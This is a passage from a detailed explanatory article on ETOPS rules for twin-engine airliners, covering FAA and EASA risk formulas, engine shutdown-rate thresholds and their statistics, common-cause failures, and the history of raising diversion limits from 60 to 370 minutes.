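The diversion in the last row is almost three times as long as in the first, but the risk is about a ninth as high because risk depends on the square of the engine shutdown rate. The FAA put ETOPS flights by twins at more than 1,000 a day in 2004. If each flight lasted 10 hours, a double engine failure would occur about once in 27 years at the risk in the first row, 114 years at that in the second and 249 years at that in the third.

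The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), the circular that launched the ETOPS programme, set a target of no more than one loss of all thrust in 100 million hours from all independent causes, and no more than one in a billion hours from independent design faults. A rate of 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, with a two-hour diversion, just meets the first target. The circular did not limit the shutdown rate itself.

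EASA works down from the overall accident record. Modern jets had about 0.3 fatal accidents per million flight hours from all causes, and EASA allots one hundredth of that, or 3 in a billion, to the loss of both engines from independent causes. A rate of 0.02 with a three-hour diversion meets this target, but a rate of 0.05 with a two-hour diversion exceeds it more than threefold. Solving the simple formula for r gives the highest rate that meets it:

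60 minutes: 0.039 per 1,000 engine-hours

120 minutes: 0.027

180 minutes: 0.022.

These figures suggest why the FAA accepts 0.05 for 120 minutes only with a plan to reach 0.02.

### EASA's formula

For diversions beyond 180 minutes, EASA tightens the target to one in a billion and gives a fuller formula:

p = 2 × C × (T − t) × M × t ÷ T.

T is the planned length of the flight in hours. C is the shutdown rate in cruise, and M is the rate at maximum continuous thrust, the highest setting the remaining engine can hold without a time limit. The first engine fails during the T − t hours, and the second fails during the diversion. Dividing by T gives an average per flight hour.

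EASA takes C as half the overall rate and M as twice the overall rate. These adjustments cancel, so the formula is the simple one multiplied by (T − t) ÷ T. In EASA's example, a 20-hour flight loses an engine halfway and needs 10 hours to reach an airport. With an overall rate of 0.01,

p = 2 × 0.000005 × 10 × 0.00002 × 10 ÷ 20 = 1 in a billion.

The simple formula would give 2 in a billion, so it is the more cautious of the two. For a 5.5-hour diversion on a 16-hour flight, EASA's formula lowers the estimated risk from 1.1 to 0.7 in a billion, which is within the target.

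During the FAA's rulemaking, the British regulator and the JAA objected to a single limit of 0.01 for all diversions beyond 180 minutes. The JAA's own criteria let the rate vary from 0.014 for three-hour diversions to 0.01 for ten-hour ones. EASA's formula gives both figures for a 20-hour flight and a target of one in a billion.

The FAA replied that it wanted to remove engine reliability as a factor in setting diversion times. It reasoned that at a shutdown rate of 0.01, the risk would be low enough for any practical diversion, and nobody would have to reassess the engines each time a manufacturer asked for a longer diversion time. A single limit is simpler, and for a three-hour diversion it allows about half the risk that the JAA's figure does. But it excludes an engine with a rate of 0.012, which would meet the JAA's target for four hours.

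Under both systems the required rate drops abruptly at 180 minutes, although the risk rises smoothly with time. EASA explains that it based its older target on engines that were less reliable than modern ones. It set the new target to preserve the safety airlines had achieved, which was better than the old target required.

### The FAA's relative models

The FAA instead justified its 180-minute limit with what it calls a relative risk model, in Advisory Circular 120-42A (issued in December 1988 and cancelled in 2008). From this model it concluded that a fleet with a rate of 0.02 or less could safely fly 180-minute diversions.

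A relative model compares one kind of flying with another, so it does not need an absolute figure for acceptable risk. Under the simple formula, for example, a three-hour diversion at a rate of 0.02 is as risky as a one-hour diversion at 0.035, and a twin could make the one-hour diversion without ETOPS approval. Practicality may also have influenced the threshold, since the FAA has said that before ETOPS it considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve. Rates later fell to 0.01 or lower, partly because manufacturers and airlines worked to stay below the ETOPS limits.

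The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that led to the 2007 rule, criticised the older approach for considering only the farthest point from an airport. An engine can fail anywhere along the route, and at most points an airport is closer. The FAA therefore proposed an "ETOPS Exposure Index":

route length × average diversion distance × shutdown rate squared.

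For a 5,500-mile route with an average diversion of 800 miles, halving the rate from 0.02 to 0.01 allows the average diversion to rise to 3,200 miles without changing the index. Alternatively, the route and the average diversion can both double in length.

The index can be used to compare routes, but it is not a probability. At a one-engine speed of 400 knots, an 800-nautical-mile diversion takes two hours. With a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours, the simple formula then gives a risk of 1.6 in a billion per flight hour. Using the three-hour maximum instead gives 2.4 in a billion, so a calculation based on the worst point of the route overstates the average risk by half.

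### Where judgement comes in

Several numbers in these models are matters of judgement. EASA based its one-hundredth share on "proportions previously considered appropriate". If the share were two hundredths, the permitted rate for 180 minutes would rise from 0.022 to 0.032. EASA took its factors for cruise and maximum continuous thrust from ten years of manufacturers' data on large engines, but the factor for maximum continuous thrust is an estimate. If the remaining engine failed at four times the overall rate instead of twice, the risk would double.

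Engineers also have to predict how well fixes will work. If five engines have stopped because of the same bearing fault, a new bearing should prevent most repeats, but the fleet's past shutdown rate cannot show that it will. The FAA's 1985 circular treated statistics as a complement to engineering judgement and warned that no single measure could establish reliability.

The models cautiously treat the loss of both engines as the loss of the aircraft, although everyone survived the two twin-engine glides described earlier, at Gimli and in the Azores.

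A fleet's average engine shutdown rate can understate the risk of a double failure, because that risk depends on the square of the rate. If half the fleet has a rate of 0.01 and the other half 0.03, the average is 0.02, but the average of the squares is 0.0005 instead of 0.0004. The risk is then 25 percent higher than the average rate suggests. If headwinds lengthen a diversion from 180 minutes to 206, the risk also rises by about 14 percent.

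### What 250,000 hours can prove

The thresholds apply to the fleet's observed shutdown rate, which may be higher or lower than the engine's true rate. For example, a new engine model that has run for 250,000 hours without a shutdown, all within the past year, has an observed rate of zero, although its true rate must be higher.

If shutdowns happen at random and we expect m of them, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m). This is 5 percent when m is about 3. After no events in n hours, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here it gives

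3 ÷ 250,000 = 0.012 per 1,000 hours.

Even a perfect record over the minimum period therefore falls just short of demonstrating 0.01, which would take 300,000 hours without a shutdown.

Five shutdowns in 250,000 hours give an observed rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours. If the expected number were about 10.5, the chance of seeing five or fewer would be 5 percent, so the upper bound on the rate is 10.5 ÷ 250,000, or 0.042 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a three-hour diversion carries a risk of about 1 in 100 million per flight hour, more than four times the 2.4 in a billion calculated above.

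| Threshold | Most shutdowns allowed in 250,000 hours | 95 percent upper bound with that many | Most shutdowns that would demonstrate the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.078 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.042 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.025 | Not possible even with 0 |

EASA's guidance normally sets a lower experience threshold of 100,000 engine-hours for a new engine and 50,000 for one derived from an earlier model, with 12 months of service in either case. With no shutdowns in 100,000 hours, the upper bound on the shutdown rate is 0.03 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is too high to demonstrate even a rate of 0.02.

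The FAA chose 250,000 hours in 1985 because the assessment could not normally produce meaningful results with fewer. The aim was to reveal trends and significant problems, which engineers could then correct. Neither the FAA nor EASA treats these hours as statistical proof. According to EASA, an engine must run for 3,000 to 4,000 hours before its problems become apparent. A fleet of 250 engines that had each run for 1,000 hours would reach the FAA's total before faults caused by wear appeared, so both regulators also consider the hours on the most heavily used engines.

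This is a reasonable way to find faults, and designers usually have evidence from related engines that isn't included in the calculation. But an approval based on the minimum experience therefore rests partly on trust in the engineering. The uncertainty shrinks as the fleet grows. If an engine has 50 shutdowns in 2.5 million hours, its observed rate is again 0.02 per 1,000 hours, but the upper bound is only about 0.025.

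### One mistake on several engines

If engines failed independently, adding more would make a total loss of power almost impossible. Industry and government experts advising the FAA calculated that a three-engine aircraft could have a shutdown rate of 0.2, 20 times the twin's 0.01, and still be no more likely than the twin to lose all its engines.

In May 1983 a three-engine Lockheed L-1011, flying from Miami to Nassau as Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, came close to ditching. Mechanics had fitted magnetic chip detectors, which collect metal particles from the oil, without the seals that keep the oil in, so all three engines leaked. The crew shut one down and turned back, and then the other two stopped. They restarted the first and landed at Miami.

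If three engines failed independently at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the chance of all of them failing in the same hour would be about 1 in 125 trillion. That figure doesn't apply to Flight 855, because a single maintenance error affected every engine. In its 2003 proposal, the FAA used the flight as an example of a common-cause failure. The agency named common causes, fuel exhaustion and cascading failures as the biggest threat to long-range flights, however many engines an aircraft has. Other common causes include contaminated fuel, birds and volcanic ash, which severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747 over Alaska. In a cascading failure, one engine stops and the extra load makes a worn second engine fail.

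Very few shared failures are enough to outweigh the independent ones. Suppose that a fraction b of first shutdowns have a cause that also stops the other engine. The risk from shared causes is then 2 × r × b per flight hour, compared with 2 × r² × t from independent ones. The two are equal when

b = r × t.

For a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours and a three-hour diversion, b is 0.00006, or about 1 shutdown in 17,000. A fleet would need more than 800 million engine-hours to produce 17,000 shutdowns, so no service record of ordinary size can show that shared causes are rare enough. If engineers halve the shutdown rate and b stays the same, the independent risk falls to a quarter of its earlier level but the shared risk falls only to half, so shared causes make up more of the remaining risk.

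The FAA addresses this threat mainly through maintenance. Section 121.374 of its rules generally forbids an airline to work on the same or a similar ETOPS significant system on both engines during one visit, if a mistake could make the system fail. These systems include the engines and other equipment that is especially important on a long diversion. If the airline cannot avoid the work, it must use a different technician on each side, or have a second qualified person directly supervise one technician who does both. In either case, a qualified person must test the work on the ground, and in flight if the airline's verification programme requires it.

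Using two technicians helps when one has misunderstood the task, but both could still fit parts that the stores supplied without seals. Testing protects better against that kind of error. The airline may do the in-flight check on a normal passenger flight if the crew complete it by the ETOPS entry point. The leaks on Flight 855 appeared on a short flight, so such a check would probably have revealed them in time. It could miss a slower fault, and might have missed the chafing fuel line on Air Transat Flight 236.

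These maintenance rules apply only to twins. In 2007 the FAA decided that aircraft with more than two engines were reliable enough, and had enough redundancy in their engines and systems, to do without an ETOPS maintenance programme. An L-1011 would therefore be exempt, even though the FAA's own example of a maintenance error on several engines involved an L-1011. The exemption makes sense for engine failures that are independent, but not for those with a shared cause, such as the same maintenance error on several engines.

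### Diversions with both engines running

The shutdown rate also leaves out emergencies that do not involve the engines. The FAA's estimates for two of them allow a rough comparison.

| Event | Occurrences per billion flight hours |
|---|---|
| One engine shut down on a twin, at a rate of 0.02 | 40,000 |
| One engine shut down on a twin, at a rate of 0.01 | 20,000 |
| Loss of cabin pressure, most estimates | 100 to 1,000 |
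| Cargo or baggage fire | 100 |
| Both engines lost independently, at 0.02 and three hours | 2.4 |
| Both engines lost independently, at 0.01 and 5.5 hours | 1.1 |

A single shutdown is by far the most common of these events, and crews normally land safely after one. A cargo fire is about 40 times as likely as an independent double failure at the 180-minute threshold, but the difference in danger is smaller because the suppression system can hold back most fires if it lasts long enough. The fire estimate is uncertain, since the FAA's Seattle certification office received only five reports of such fires between 1999 and 2004.

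The likelihood of a medical emergency depends more on the number of people on board and the length of the flight than on the aircraft's design. A sick passenger does not normally endanger the flight, but a five-hour diversion could delay treatment until it is too late to help. Because a closer airport might help that passenger and a more reliable engine would not, the FAA's preference for keeping diversions short still makes sense for very reliable aircraft.

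For twins with a rate of 0.01 or less, the FAA lets the most time-limited system on the aircraft set the maximum diversion time.

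## How the limit was raised from 60 minutes to more than five hours

The FAA reached that position in 2007, thirty years after it first let airlines fly twin-engine jets more than 60 minutes from an airport. It raised the limit in steps, usually because manufacturers or airlines had asked it to, and attached new conditions to most of the increases.

| Year | Limit | Main sponsor | Evidence or argument | Main conditions |
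|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes | Eastern Air Lines | Many airports and stable weather in the Caribbean | That region only |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | Boeing | Jet engine records, and twins' flights under other countries' rules | Separate approval of aircraft and airline; backup power; longer-lasting fire suppression |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | Manufacturers and airlines | Three years of ETOPS flights; a model of relative risk | Shutdown rate of 0.02; a year at 120 minutes |
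| 1994 | 138 minutes | FAA | Need for a step between 120 and 180 minutes | North Atlantic only, until 2007 |
| 2000 | 207 minutes | United and other airlines, with Boeing and Airbus | More airports near the preferred North Pacific routes | Exceptional use; backed-up power for fuel pumps |
| 2007 | 240 minutes and more | Committee advising the FAA | Two decades of ETOPS flights | Shutdown rate of 0.01; satellite voice link; named regions |
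| 2011 | 330 minutes (Boeing 777) | Boeing | The 777's record and the 2007 standards | Airline approval for named pairs of cities |
| 2014 | 370 minutes (Airbus A350) | Airbus | Tests and analysis before the aircraft entered service | Separate airline approval |

The last two rows are type design approvals, which certify the aircraft's capability but do not authorize any airline to use it. At a one-engine speed of 400 knots, 370 minutes is about 2,470 nautical miles, compared with 400 nautical miles under the 60-minute rule.

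### The Caribbean exception

Eastern Air Lines had agreed to buy several Airbus A300s, which are wide-body twin-engine jets, and wanted to use them on more routes. In 1977 its president, Frank Borman, asked the FAA for a limit of at least 75 minutes and pointed out that ICAO's guidance allowed 90. The FAA let Eastern fly A300s from New York to San Juan, and Air Florida fly Boeing 737s from New York to Port-au-Prince. It based the decision mainly on the region, which DeSantis describes as having many airports, reliable communications and mild weather.

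ICAO's 90-minute guidance allowed flights farther from an airport than the figure suggests, because it measured the time with all engines running. At 480 knots, 90 minutes is 720 nautical miles, while Eastern's 75 minutes on one engine at 400 knots came to 500 nautical miles. Foreign airlines had been flying A300s across the North Atlantic and the Indian Ocean under the ICAO guidance since 1976. When the FAA allowed 120 minutes, or 800 nautical miles, in 1985, it let US airlines do roughly what foreign airlines already did.

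### Resistance to twins over the ocean

Boeing began asking for a longer limit in 1980. The best-known refusal came from Lynn Helms, the FAA administrator, who told a Boeing vice president that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine airliners fly long routes over water. Helms did not take office until April 1981, though accounts often date the remark to 1980. The quotation comes from *Legend and Legacy*, Robert Serling's history of Boeing, which was published in 1991, long after the conversation.

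Helms's opposition is better documented for 1983. In February, Aviation Week quoted him as saying that ocean flights would need three or four engines "for quite some time". In September he told a conference that he was worried less about engine reliability than about what the remaining engine would have to do after a failure. If one engine broke apart and damaged the aircraft, the aircraft might have to descend to between 7,000 and 21,000 feet, where icing is worst. The other engine would then have to keep it flying while also powering the electrical and hydraulic systems and removing ice. Helms also suggested that the 60-minute limit might be too long.

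Two incidents that summer probably hurt Boeing. In July, an Air Canada 767 ran out of fuel and glided to a landing at Gimli. A month later, the engines of a United 767 with 197 passengers began to overheat as it descended through thunderstorms. The crew shut both down, and the aircraft lost about 4,900 feet before they restarted them.

Dick Taylor, the Boeing vice president whom Helms had turned down, answered him in a paper to the Royal Aeronautical Society later that year. He argued that extra engines would not have helped an aircraft with no fuel, and that thirteen countries had let twins fly extended routes without trouble. He also accepted the need for redundant power and proposed changes to the aircraft. Boeing then tested a 767 with a fourth electrical generator, driven by a hydraulic motor, and offered fire suppression that would last the whole diversion. These additions reportedly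 changed Helms's mind before he left office in January 1984.

Other critics objected on principle. A representative of the British Air Line Pilots Association argued in 1983 that longer limits would amount to allowing passenger flights over water on a single engine, which regulators did not allow over land. McDonnell Douglas, which then made no long-range twin, called ETOPS a "totally new risk". *Continuing the Etops Debate A Philosophy of Safety Overview* (1990) quotes the safety analyst Robert Besco, who thought that the failure of one system should not put an aircraft in an emergency.

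Better engines don't fully answer Besco's objection, because however rare failures are, a twin has only one engine left after the first, while a four-engine aircraft has three. The FAA accepts this lower redundancy if the chance of needing the extra engines is low enough. Whether that is reasonable depends on how well anyone can measure very small risks and how often a single cause stops several engines.

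ICAO, by contrast, was moving toward a stricter limit. In 1983 its study group found that the 90-minute guidance had no rationale and recommended 60 minutes for twins. Airbus objected that its aircraft had been flying safely under the existing guidance. The group settled on 60 minutes as the point beyond which a twin would need special approval. The FAA's 1985 circular therefore relaxed the rules for US airlines, but the same framework brought new requirements for some airlines elsewhere.

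### TWA's fuel savings

On 1 February 1985 TWA flew a Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris, the first ETOPS flight with paying passengers. The airline followed a 75-minute limit under the FAA's draft circular, since the final version did not appear until June. Eleven FAA representatives were on board to watch the engine readings.

According to DeSantis, the 767 burned about 10,000 pounds of fuel an hour, 7,000 pounds less than the three-engine Lockheed L-1011 that TWA normally used. Over a flight of 6 hours and 32 minutes the difference was

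7,000 × 6.53 = 45,700 pounds, or nearly 21 tonnes.

Very little of this came from the shorter route. The 75-minute limit cut 76 nautical miles from the track TWA would have flown under the 60-minute rule, saving about 10 minutes and 1,600 pounds of fuel. The rest came from using a smaller, newer aircraft with one fewer engine. An airline could get some of that benefit without ETOPS. In March 1984, El Al flew a 767 from Montreal to Tel Aviv while staying within 60 minutes of an airport.

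TWA spent $2.6 million on each 767 to meet the ETOPS standard. At an assumed fuel price of 80 cents a gallon, each crossing saved about $5,500 in fuel, so the conversion would pay for itself after about 480 crossings, or 16 months at one a day.

This comparison overstates the 767's advantage, because the 767 carried fewer people than the L-1011. Estimates of the cost per passenger from St. Louis to Paris are a fairer measure. A full Boeing 747 with 370 passengers cost $56,000 to fly, or $151 each, and a full 767 with 190 passengers cost $30,000, or $158 each. But if only 190 people wanted to travel, the 747 would cost nearly $295 each, because an aircraft that size burns almost as much fuel when it is partly empty. The strongest commercial argument for ETOPS was that it let airlines fly directly between cities with too few passengers to fill a jumbo jet.

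### From 120 to 180 minutes

The early ETOPS flights went less smoothly than the FAA had hoped. Between May 1985 and December 1986, Boeing recorded 25 significant events on 13,000 flights, about one in every 520. The aircraft turned back or diverted in 21 of them, and six of the events happened more than 60 minutes from an airport. An FAA official admitted to being "a little surprised" by the number of engine problems in the first six months. In three cases, maintenance faults caused an oil loss that forced the crew to shut down an engine.

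By 1987, manufacturers and airlines were asking for a 180-minute limit. Under the 120-minute limit, twin-engine airliners could not fly from the US mainland to Hawaii, and bad weather in Iceland or Greenland could force them onto longer routes across the Atlantic. Supporters also argued that crews would be safer with a wider choice of airports.

The engine data looked excellent, but the sample was small. Pratt & Whitney's engine for the 767 had not shut down on the ETOPS part of a flight since September 1985, and General Electric's never had. If the first 13,000 flights spent an average of two hours beyond the threshold, that was 52,000 engine-hours for the twin-engine aircraft. By the rule of three, no shutdowns in that time would show only that the rate was below about 0.058 per 1,000 engine-hours. One of the General Electric models had shut down 27 times in other flying. Jerald Davis of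 the FAA was right to say in 1987 that the record needed to grow, since no combination of aircraft and engine had yet reached a million engine-hours.

The FAA had also commissioned a review from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT found no clear statement of how regulators were assessing the risk. It objected to measuring the limit in minutes of flight in still air, because a headwind could make a diversion last longer than the fire suppression. It also found it odd that airlines did not have to practise a long single-engine diversion before carrying passengers, since airlines that did so voluntarily had found problems. The FAA at first resisted a request from the US pilots' union to release the review, and published it a year later, in April 1988.

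In January 1988 three 767s, two of them on ETOPS flights, diverted within four days because of engine trouble. In February the FAA's new administrator, Allan McArtor, told his staff to finish work on the 180-minute limit by the autumn. Aviation Week reported that manufacturers had put strong pressure on the agency.

The circular of December 1988 set more requirements for the 180-minute limit, including a lower engine shutdown rate, a year of experience at 120 minutes and enough fire suppression to last the diversion. Modifying a 767 to provide three hours of suppression cost only about $20,000. The circular did not address the review's point about wind. The FAA did so in 2007, but only for diversion limits beyond 180 minutes. American Airlines flew a trial from Dallas to Hawaii in January 1989 and had the first 180-minute approval by April.

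### The 15 percent extensions

Each of the two main limits later gained an extension of 15 percent:

120 × 1.15 = 138 minutes

180 × 1.15 = 207 minutes.

The original 1985 circular allowed diversion times of up to 138 minutes. The FAA dropped this limit in 1988, when the 180-minute limit seemed to make it unnecessary, and restored it by policy letter in 1994. In 2007 the FAA let airlines use the 138-minute limit in any suitable region.

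The 207-minute limit took longer to arrange. Boeing and Airbus approached regulators together in 1996, and the FAA issued its policy in March 2000. Among other conditions, the aircraft's electrical system had to be able to power at least one fuel pump in each main tank, which in effect excluded the 767. In May 2000, United became the first airline to win approval, with the 777.

### Experience the airline must have

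An airline also has to qualify for longer limits in stages. The 1988 circular required no minimum experience for 75-minute approval. Approval for 120 minutes required 12 consecutive months of flying the same combination of aircraft and engine, and approval for 180 minutes required another 12 months of ETOPS at the 120-minute limit. An airline seeking 207 minutes already had to hold 180-minute approval.

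The 2007 rule applies the same condition to 240 minutes. Airbus complained that the FAA had not specified how much experience an airline needed between 180 and 240 minutes. The agency preferred to judge each application individually. An airline that took every step at the standard pace would need at least four years with an aircraft type, including the two years of ETOPS required before routes beyond 240 minutes.

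A year of service gives little evidence of how reliable a small fleet's engines are. Ten twins flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year. If their engines shut down at a rate of 0.04 per 1,000 hours, twice the limit for 180-minute approval, the airline would expect 2.9 shutdowns but would still have about a one-in-five chance of seeing no more than one. The year is a better test of the airline's routines, such as whether mechanics record oil consumption properly and whether dispatchers keep track of alternates through a winter.

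Under accelerated approval, an airline replaces some or all of the waiting time with evidence that its procedures work. In what the FAA calls "accelerated ETOPS", it reduces the number of months required, and in "simulated ETOPS" it accepts equivalent experience instead. For example, an airline might prepare and dispatch ordinary flights as if they were ETOPS flights, so that any early mistakes happen within an hour of an airport. With either method, the airline must complete at least one validation flight before the FAA approves it.

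The airline must show that it can match the world fleet's engine reliability. The 2007 rule lets it do so through service experience, validated procedures or both. These procedures include checking the aircraft before departure, controlling spare parts and monitoring each engine's condition.

Anthony Broderick, a senior FAA official, warned in 1989 that service experience had been instrumental in giving the agency confidence in airlines' maintenance, dispatch and training. A trial with a prepared team may not show how well the same procedures work on an understaffed night shift. Accelerated approval is therefore easier to justify for an airline that already runs ETOPS with another aircraft than for one new to ETOPS.

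### The dispute over the 2007 rule

By 2000 the FAA was running a large ETOPS programme through circulars and policy letters that had begun as exceptions to one regulation. It asked its rulemaking advisory committee to turn them into permanent rules, to consider diversions beyond 180 minutes, and to cover aircraft with any number of engines. A working group of more than 50 people from airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions, regulators and the families of accident victims spent over two years on this. The FAA closed the group's meetings to the public in a notice of June 2000.

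The agency published the group's proposal almost unchanged in November 2003 and presented it as a consensus. More than 50 organisations then commented. Many operators and makers of three- and four-engine aircraft objected to the expense, citing their 35 years of safe flying.

The FAA's best reply was that most of those 35 years had been spent on routes within reasonable reach of an airport. That record is weak evidence about flights over the poles or the far south, which were becoming more common. US airlines made 1,600 flights on the four main polar routes in 2004. The industry expected that number to double by 2010, and all airlines together to make 39,000 a year. Canada counted 142,000 flights over its Arctic in 2004, up from 85,000 in 1999. However, many of these flights could stay within 180 minutes of an airport, so the new rule would affect far fewer flights than these totals.

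Qantas tried to use the FAA's other argument, about diversions unrelated to engines, against the rule. It said that the proposal ignored the main cause of diversions, passengers' needs, and that a time-based limit was arbitrary. It also warned that the rule would stop nearly all its flights from Australia to the Americas and Africa. The FAA answered that Qantas's examples were further reason to plan for diversions. That seems right, since a sick passenger needs an open airport within reach whether the aircraft has two engines or four. Qantas's prediction about its routes was less convincing, because the rule let operators of larger aircraft exceed 180 minutes if they met its requirements.

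Qantas also wanted to loosen the rules for twin-engine airliners by starting ETOPS at 120 minutes instead of 60. The FAA refused. It credited the success of ETOPS to "the deliberate and limited step process" of allowing longer diversions as designs improved.

The critics won several concessions from the FAA. For aircraft with more than two engines, it exempted all-cargo flights and did not require ETOPS maintenance programmes, though it still believed that every operator would benefit from one. It also dropped the requirement for passenger recovery plans on ETOPS flights with diversion times of up to 180 minutes, and gave operators of larger aircraft six years to extend their cargo fire suppression.

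The agency also admitted that its draft had wrongly counted new business opportunities for larger airliners and business jets as an economic benefit. It had assumed that the old rules restricted these aircraft's long flights. Because they did not, the new rule added costs for these aircraft without giving them any new freedom.

The FAA put the total cost at $20.9 million over 16 years, or $12.4 million in present value. Its figure of $7.7 million for larger aircraft covered only US airlines and manufacturers, so it left out any cost to foreign airlines such as Qantas if their regulators adopted similar rules. Even so, an average of $1.3 million a year is small for an industry in which one engine shutdown could cost an airline most of that. The total was low partly because the FAA had agreed to drop the maintenance programmes because of their cost.

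Most of the companies making safety arguments about the limits had a commercial interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Boeing was selling the 777, a large long-range twin-engine jet, against Airbus's four-engine A340, and longer limits for twins helped the 777.

### The limits beyond 240 minutes

Soon after the rule appeared, Ekstrand, Pandey and Spenser (2007) set out Boeing's plans in *The New FAA ETOPS Rule*. They thought a limit of about 330 minutes would allow the best route between any two points on earth. The target came from geography and the market, and Boeing then had to show that its aircraft could meet it.

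In November 2009 the Airbus A330 became the first aircraft approved for 240 minutes. Air New Zealand made the first 240-minute flight with a 777 in 2011, from Los Angeles to Auckland. The airline could have flown the route under the 180-minute limit, but the 240-minute limit allowed a slightly more direct track. In December 2015 the airline used a 330-minute approval to open a route from Auckland to Buenos Aires. By then, European regulators had approved the A350 for up to 370 minutes through a process called early ETOPS, before the aircraft had carried any passengers.

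### Whether longer limits cost safety

Twin-engine airliners made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004, according to the FAA. Defense Daily, citing Boeing's statistics, reported that 92 airlines were then making about 1,000 such flights a day. By 2007, 143 operators were making 1,750 a day, and the total since 1985 had reached 5.5 million, according to Ekstrand and colleagues.

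Over the same period, shutdown rates fell from about 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours to 0.01 or lower. Some airlines reached that level early. By 1992 both major Canadian carriers had rates below 0.01, and one had a rate of 0.006 on its 767s.

The risk to each flight therefore probably fell even as the limit rose. Under the simple formula for independent failures, a three-hour diversion at a rate of 0.01 carries less than half the risk of a two-hour diversion at 0.02. But there were at least 30 times as many flights, so the expected total number of double failures rose about elevenfold. Even so, if each flight lasted 10 hours, the formula gives only one double failure in about 450 years at 2004 traffic levels.

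Ekstrand and two colleagues, who all worked for Boeing, report that no aircraft had ever had a landing accident after an extended diversion from the ETOPS part of a flight. The wording is narrow and presumably leaves out Air Transat Flight 236, which was close enough to the Azores to glide there when its second engine stopped. It also covers only landings. Most of the 5.5 million flights never diverted, so the claim is based on a much smaller number of diversions.

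The hardest accident to classify came later, in 2009, when Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed in the mid-Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. DeSantis does not count it against ETOPS, because investigators blamed faulty airspeed sensors and the pilots' response. That exclusion is reasonable, since two more engines would not have prevented either problem. But the crash does show that twin-engine airliners can have a clean record on the dangers ETOPS addresses and still have fatal accidents on long flights.

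The causes of diversions are harder to establish than the number of flights, and Ekstrand and colleagues give no breakdown. Diversions in the 1980s involved oil leaks, high oil temperatures and engine surges, while two decades later Qantas cited passengers as the cause. This shift would be expected as engines improve, since passengers fall ill at much the same rate regardless of the engines.

### What made engines more reliable

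The FAA gives ETOPS much of the credit for the fall in engine shutdowns, because manufacturers and airlines worked to stay below its limits. Pratt & Whitney, for example, urged airlines to look for the frayed wires, missing clamps and loose nuts that had stopped engines on ETOPS aircraft.

The most persuasive evidence that ETOPS maintenance prevents engine shutdowns comes from United Airlines' four-engine 747s. A United engineer told an industry symposium that the airline had applied ETOPS maintenance to these aircraft and greatly reduced their shutdowns. Because the ETOPS rules didn't apply to them, closer supervision by the regulator can't explain the improvement. Other changes at United could still explain part of it, as the airline had no fleet without ETOPS maintenance for comparison.

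But engines had been improving long before 1985. The FAA required airlines to overhaul turbine engines every 1,000 hours in 1958 and every 8,000 hours by 1968. Airlines also had a financial reason to prevent engine shutdowns. At a seminar in 1991, airline staff put the average cost of a shutdown at $850,000, more than a typical aircraft's annual profit of $639,000, according to an industry study. That would have justified a good deal of extra maintenance even without a rule.

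ETOPS probably sped up the improvement and spread good practice between airlines, but it can't be credited with all of the halving in the shutdown rate. Comparing twins with larger aircraft would not isolate its effect, because manufacturers fitted some of the same engines to both, and a fix made for ETOPS also benefited aircraft outside the programme. General Electric's CF6-80C2, for example, was used on both the 767 and the 747.

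## How a new aircraft is approved without a service record

Manufacturers could fix engine faults like these because aircraft in service had revealed them. The FAA's original approval method also relied on service experience, and normally required 250,000 engine-hours before the first assessment. A new aircraft starts with none, and ten twins flying ten hours a day would need almost three and a half years to accumulate that many. In the meantime, their airlines could not fly them on most ocean routes.

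Boeing wanted the 777 to have ETOPS approval from the day the FAA certified it, but no procedure for this existed. In May 1994 the FAA issued special conditions, which are design requirements for one particular aircraft. These replaced service time with other evidence. The FAA revised them in the Federal Register (2003), where it listed five elements, none of which it thought was enough alone: design for reliability, lessons from earlier aircraft, tests, demonstrated reliability and a system for tracking problems. This approach became known as early ETOPS, and the 2007 rule opened it to every manufacturer.

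Appendix K, in the copy that CustomsMobile reproduces, now gives manufacturers of twins three methods.

| Method | Service before approval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Service experience | 250,000 engine-hours | Shutdown rate, fixes for past failures, a test of diversions in flight |
| Early ETOPS | None | Lessons from earlier aircraft, analysis, engine and flight tests, problem tracking |
| Combined | 15,000 engine-hours | Most of the early ETOPS evidence, with a shorter flight test |

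### Lessons and analysis

Under early ETOPS, the manufacturer reviews the problems that stopped engines or caused diversions on its earlier aircraft, or could have, and shows what it has changed to prevent them. It must include parts from suppliers and, as far as it can reasonably get the information, similar equipment on other manufacturers' aircraft. Engine makers do a similar review under section 33.201 of the FAA's engine rules. Their review normally covers ten years of service, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) Eligibility for Turbine Engines* (2010).

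One design requirement for all new ETOPS engines applies a lesson from past experience. The oil tank must not lose a hazardous amount of oil if a mechanic leaves the cap off or fits it badly. Manufacturers usually put a valve in the filler to prevent this. The FAA does not accept a maintenance instruction as a substitute, which is sensible because the requirement is meant to protect against mechanics not following instructions.

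Early ETOPS approval uses service experience from other aircraft. That experience is most useful where the new design resembles the older ones, so the manufacturer must separately test any technology or manufacturing technique it has not used before.

The manufacturer also analyses how the aircraft would cope with its longest flight and longest diversion. For example, the aircraft must be able to divert with the worst ice that could build up during a 15-minute hold, on the approach, or at the lower altitude it would fly after an engine failure or decompression. It needs at least three independent sources of electrical power. The analysis also covers crew workload and the physical needs of everyone on board.

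If the manufacturer uses analysis to show that the engines are reliable enough, it aims for the same shutdown rates as in the service method, 0.02, or 0.01 beyond 180 minutes. Here the rates are a design goal rather than a fleet's actual record, and nobody knows whether the engines meet them until airlines fly them.

### Three thousand cycles on the ground

The main engine test runs one engine for at least 3,000 cycles, each simulating a flight from engine start to shutdown. An aircraft that makes two flights a day would take about four years to complete that many. The FAA cited Boeing data showing that 95 percent of significant new failure types appear on engine installations with 3,000 cycles or fewer.

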